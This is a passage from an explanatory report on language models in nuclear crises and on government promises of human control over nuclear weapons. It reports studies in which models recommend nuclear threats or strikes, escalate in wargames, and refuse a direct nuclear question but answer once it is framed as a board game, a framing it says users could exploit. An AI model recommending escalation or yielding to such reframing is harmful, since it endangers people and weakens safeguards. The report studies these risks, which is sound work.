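In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published a test that avoids some of these problems by asking about one decision at a time. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The others concerned arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country does. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country was making the decision and varying some of the wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

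In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, two Chinese models, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

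GPT-5.2, which took part in both experiments, reached the tactical level in every tournament game with a deadline but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Part of the difference arises because the tournament result counts games, while the benchmark result counts individual answers. If a model chose nuclear use on 2% of turns, it would do so at least once in about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of the games with deadlines. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the set-up, because the benchmark had no territory to win, no opponent that kept escalating and no final turn.

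The models also chose nuclear options more often for some countries than for others, averaging 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries rely more on early nuclear threats. The wording of the scenario had less effect. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

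### The same question, five answers

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This does not mean the models were guessing, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on just 44% of prompts. More worryingly, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 24% of prompts.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when an officer describes a particular crisis. If the officer asks once, there is an 80% chance that he won't see that recommendation. If he asks five times, there is a 67% chance that at least one answer will recommend the threat, and he will know that the model's advice is unstable. He would still have to judge which answer was right. A more consistent model is also not necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but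 recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

A weakness of the benchmark is its fixed list of options, which left out sending a private message, consulting allies and asking for more information. To test the effect, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, reviewers could match most of the alternatives that models proposed to an option already on the list, and only one alternative contained a nuclear element. The fixed list therefore probably hid few nuclear recommendations, but it did hide some diplomatic ones. In the arms-control questions, models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

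### Can better instructions reduce escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce escalation without retraining the model. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, to rerun the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
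|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to write down ways to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the "temperature", which makes answers less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting evidently helped more than giving it general advice. It also reduced nuclear actions from about six across ten runs to none, though one or two bad runs could account for all six.

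Elbaum and Panter tested one small model in one scenario, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They chose the model as a hard test because it had less safety training than most, but a small model may also be easier to steer. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model told to de-escalate might give in to an aggressor, which would be the wrong policy if Jervis's deterrence model applied.

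Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely answer is restrained. A model that recommended a strike 60% of the time would recommend it almost every time at the lowest setting. If fewer than 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, a few careless words might increase it. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

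### Playing a part

Touchent also ran into a problem that affects all these games. When asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. In that game, only one side had nuclear weapons, the decision came in the final round, and the other side could not retaliate.

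A move in such a game is weak evidence of what a model would tell a president. But the refusals are not very reassuring, because a user could avoid them by calling a real decision a game, and military planners have ordinary reasons to run wargames. Refusals were also rare in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which used the names of real countries and called for a recommendation.

Payne also gave his models characters to play. He compares Gemini to Nixon and his madman theory, partly because Gemini wrote that it projected "unpredictable bravado". But Gemini was playing Beta's leader at the time, and its instructions described that leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so it may simply have been following them. Payne answers that each model kept its distinctive style when it switched sides. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it does not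 show how any of them would behave without a part to play.

### Are models more aggressive than people?

No humans played the tournament's scenarios, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) said that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios". The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark has no human answers either. Lamparth's game had human players but no nuclear weapons.

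People's choices in simulated nuclear crises depend on the situation, so experiments with people alone do not settle how models compare with them. Officials in Pauly's wargames held back, while most of Weiner and Kütt's participants, facing incoming missiles, retaliated. A fair comparison would require giving experts and models the same scenarios, rules and information, and repeating the questions, since people may be inconsistent too.

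Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models might be more aggressive because of the texts they are trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter their enemies, while officials keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn a distorted picture. This explanation is plausible and fits the result for GPT-4-Base, but none of these experiments tested it by changing the training data.

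Analysts also disagree about what the games are useful for. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI simulations can test theories of nuclear strategy across many more scenarios than history provides. Panda and Reddie reply in effect that models playing wargames produce data about models rather than people. They think models would be more useful for writing scenarios and analysing what human players do.

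The Cuban Missile Crisis supports their caution because it ended with concessions from both sides, one of them secret. The tournament's players had no private channel to arrange such a deal, so thousands more games under the same rules would not show how leaders find a way out of such a crisis.

### Newer models

None of these experiments tested the models that the leading companies were offering at the end of 2026. The closest is *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which put eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, through a simulated dispute over Greenland but did not test nuclear decisions. Opus 4.7 escalated least, but all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. The paper argues that this result reflects how the models represent power, not just bad prompts. But if the models were simply responding to the prompt, reframing the scenario would also be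 expected to change their behaviour.

Newer models may follow instructions more closely, which would help when the instructions call for restraint but could do harm when they reward winning. Payne has published his code, so other researchers could rerun the tournament with current models, include accidents that de-escalate the crisis as well as ones that escalate it, and add a peace agreement that both sides could accept.

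## What human control requires

No nuclear-armed government has proposed letting a language model choose between a nuclear strike and defeat, as the models did in these games. Seven of the nine have publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons, or at least over the decision to use them. They have said much less about what the person in control must know or be able to do.

### What governments have promised

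In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. They did so in a paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. American officials put almost the same sentence into a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

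In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement extended this position to China, but it covered only the decision, not the warning beforehand or the orders afterwards. Congress's rule in the defence act for 2025 concerns the execution of a president's decision. It states that AI "should not" compromise human action, which is weaker than a ban.

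The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence act, finished by a Senate committee in June, that would, if enacted, prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

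The same association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, collected the seven states' commitments in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | What the human must know or do |
| Britain (2022) | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Which steps need a person, though Britain also signed the joint paper |
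| France (2022, cited again in 2026) | The joint paper's promise on "informing and executing" decisions | Which actions count as critical |
| China (2024 and 2025) | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", with people taking "ultimate responsibility" | Warning and advice |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | Whether a person must approve each step |
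| India (2026) | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Warning and advice |
| Pakistan (undated) | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | What counts as meaningful |

The list includes no commitment from Israel or North Korea. Pakistan has also accepted the wording on "informing" decisions by endorsing a document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. China and India have not endorsed the declarations from this series of summits, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026). Russia objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Russia has not defined "decisive role" either.

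Nuclear states have been less willing to accept a common rule. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear states to publish policies putting this into practice. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), no nuclear state voted in favour.

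Three of the resolution's opponents had made a very similar promise, but the resolution was broader because it covered the whole command system and asked governments to tell others how they were complying. The American delegation objected to another resolution on military AI that year because it might lead to a "global governance regime". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on nuclear command as reflecting the same outlook. The General Assembly's resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the agenda for the 2026 session.

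The United States, Russia and France repeated their promises in national reports for the NPT review conference that began in April 2026. In its July factsheet, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice.

In September, two Democratic members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked President Trump to get Xi's commitment that people would control nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than what the lawmakers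 requested because it isn't limited to nuclear launches, but it is also vaguer, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure it. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

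### When approval is not control

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the security scholar Herbert Lin imagines software that alone handles every step from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation for the president. The president would be in the loop, because he could accept or reject the recommendation, but everything he knew about the attack would come from the software he was checking. Lin adds that it is unclear whether governments' promises to keep a human in the loop cover the assessment of warnings.

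Strategic Command's commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Those data could be anything from maintenance records to missile warnings.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* sets out a minimum for real control. Leaders must know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. Lin's example suggests they also need information from other sources. A government could test whether each of these conditions is met.

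| The person needs | Without it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The deadline passes before anyone can examine the evidence | In timed exercises, does the assessment arrive early enough for staff to finish checking it? |
| Independent information | Every fact has passed through the same software | With the software switched off, can staff still tell whether an attack is under way? |
| Skill to challenge the machine | Good and bad advice look the same | How often do staff reject advice with a planted error, and how often do they reject sound advice? |
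| Authority to refuse | The person can only pass the advice on | Do the rules protect someone who refuses, and does the system stop if nobody answers? |

The third test needs the approval rates for both sound and faulty recommendations. An officer who approves 98% of sound recommendations and 95% of faulty ones is hardly exercising control, because his answer barely depends on whether the machine is right. Something similar may have happened in Gaza. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

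In a nuclear crisis, different people would meet different conditions for control. An American president has full authority to refuse to launch, but very little time and probably no skill in judging sensor data. A warning analyst has the skill and the data but cannot stop a launch. Control therefore depends on whether the analyst's doubts reach the president. If Brzezinski's call came in June 1980, he heard the missile counts before the officers' doubts. A recommendation that combined many analysts' work into a single high-confidence figure could hide their doubts completely.

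Authority to refuse is also the condition governments are least likely to grant in full. They may want an officer to be able to reject a machine's assessment, but they do not want launch crews to reject a president's valid order, because an enemy might doubt that retaliation would follow. The crew in Perimeter's bunker had to act before anything could launch, but outsiders still do not know whether the crew was free to refuse.

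### Safeguards and the conditions they serve

Human control requires **a separate source of evidence**. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation supplies the same data as a real attack. He may be too pessimistic about that case, since an AI that also had the sensors' direct feeds might have detected that they showed no launches. But he is right that people should be able to keep working competently when the AI fails, which requires keeping the direct feeds and the staff who can read them.

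Readers of an assessment also need to know where its claims came from. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule would have to apply well beyond nuclear command, because a report like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo could start in a conventional intelligence unit and end up in a president's briefing.

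**Exercises with faulty AI** train staff to challenge a machine and measure how well they do it. The exercises would need to be frequent. If staff caught the planted error in 20 exercises out of 20, their commander could be 95% confident only that they would catch at least 86% of such errors. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they would need to catch 299 in a row. Staff would also be more suspicious in an exercise than on an ordinary night. Hiding planted errors in live data would solve that problem but could cause another false alarm like the one in November 1979, so the exercises need separate computers.

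**Limits on what AI may do** differ in which conditions for human control they support. A ban on AI launching weapons preserves a person's authority to refuse, but it doesn't give that person more time or better information. For other uses, Lin considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and they can compare it with a known right answer. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail does well on all three criteria, because a mechanic can inspect the part. Using software to judge an opponent's intentions is riskier because nobody has the right answer to check its output against.

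The Senate draft would also require the military's AI and autonomous weapons to have manual controls, and would create a record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon office that tests these systems may struggle to do its job, since the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

**More decision time** makes the other conditions easier to meet. Giving up silo-based missiles would add far more time than faster analysis would, though Lin takes no position on whether to give them up.

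**Fail-safe reviews** are regular, independent examinations of everything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Reviewers could check all four conditions, though someone would still have to fix any problems they found. Odom wanted something similar after the false alarms of June 1980. The European Leadership Network (2026) asked the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT to endorse such reviews jointly. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Rome also called for them.

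Older reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that both assumptions may be false for AI, and that few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced models. Reviewers can test only the version in use at the time, so they would have to repeat the important tests after each major update.

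### Can anyone verify a promise about software?

A government can conduct these tests on itself, but its rivals also want to know whether it is keeping its promises. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not software. Lin argues that inspectors on the ground would do little better, because they would need to see the code actually in use and a determined government could disguise what that code was for. He concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

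Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is complying, and that a cheating rival could hide its code from nine inspections in ten. A clean inspection would raise its estimate of the chance of compliance only from 50% to 53%.

This is a strong objection to a treaty on AI that helps a country strike first, for instance by finding hidden submarines, because each side would gain from cheating and expect the other to cheat. It is a weaker objection to a promise to keep people in control of one's own weapons, since a government that secretly breaks this promise increases its own risk of starting a war by accident. Governments therefore have a reason to comply even without inspections. But leaders who fear a decapitation strike, or want their threats to seem automatic, may accept the risk.

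The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal commitment by the major nuclear states, ideally a binding one. Such a commitment could help officials inside each government resist risky projects, but by Fearon's standards it would do little to reassure an opponent, because a government that meant to cheat could sign it too. Changes to the weapons are easier to see and harder to fake. For example, an opponent can count the missile silos that put a president under pressure to act quickly on advice from software that the opponent cannot inspect.

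### Wars that people choose

Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that the attention to AI launching nuclear weapons is misplaced. He thinks political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives, and that this is why Biden and Xi found it so easy to promise that they wouldn't. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

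The Chinese requests are limited evidence, because a government might not advertise its most secret projects. Singer also considers it very unlikely that a leader would even consult an AI about a nuclear strike. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Trump spent hours asking Grok about an operation in Venezuela. The Soviet Union also considered a fully automatic system for retaliation before rejecting it.

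Singer is more convincing about the other ways AI could contribute to a war. Leaders who believe a small lead in AI could become permanent will spend heavily to avoid falling behind, and their rivals will feel less secure and do the same. Neither side can count the other's AI capabilities the way it counts missiles, so both may exaggerate them, as Americans exaggerated Soviet bomber and missile numbers in the 1950s. Fake images add to the confusion, and American and Pakistani leaders have already shared or reacted to some of them.

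Some people who worry about AI in nuclear command largely agree with him. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said the most consequential risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, not from AI with authority over the weapons. Because those dangers are failures of information and time, the tests for human control would help expose them, though the tests would not slow an arms race.

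Singer would prefer governments to limit hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and, he says, cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That comparison exaggerates the change, because on Blair's timetable a president facing ordinary missiles already has only seven minutes to decide. Rockets launch the gliding weapons Singer describes, so infrared satellites should still detect the launch. The greater problem is that radar would confirm the attack later, leaving the president to rely on a single kind of sensor for longer.

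Even perfect human control would leave the political causes of war in place. People were in charge on both sides when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025.
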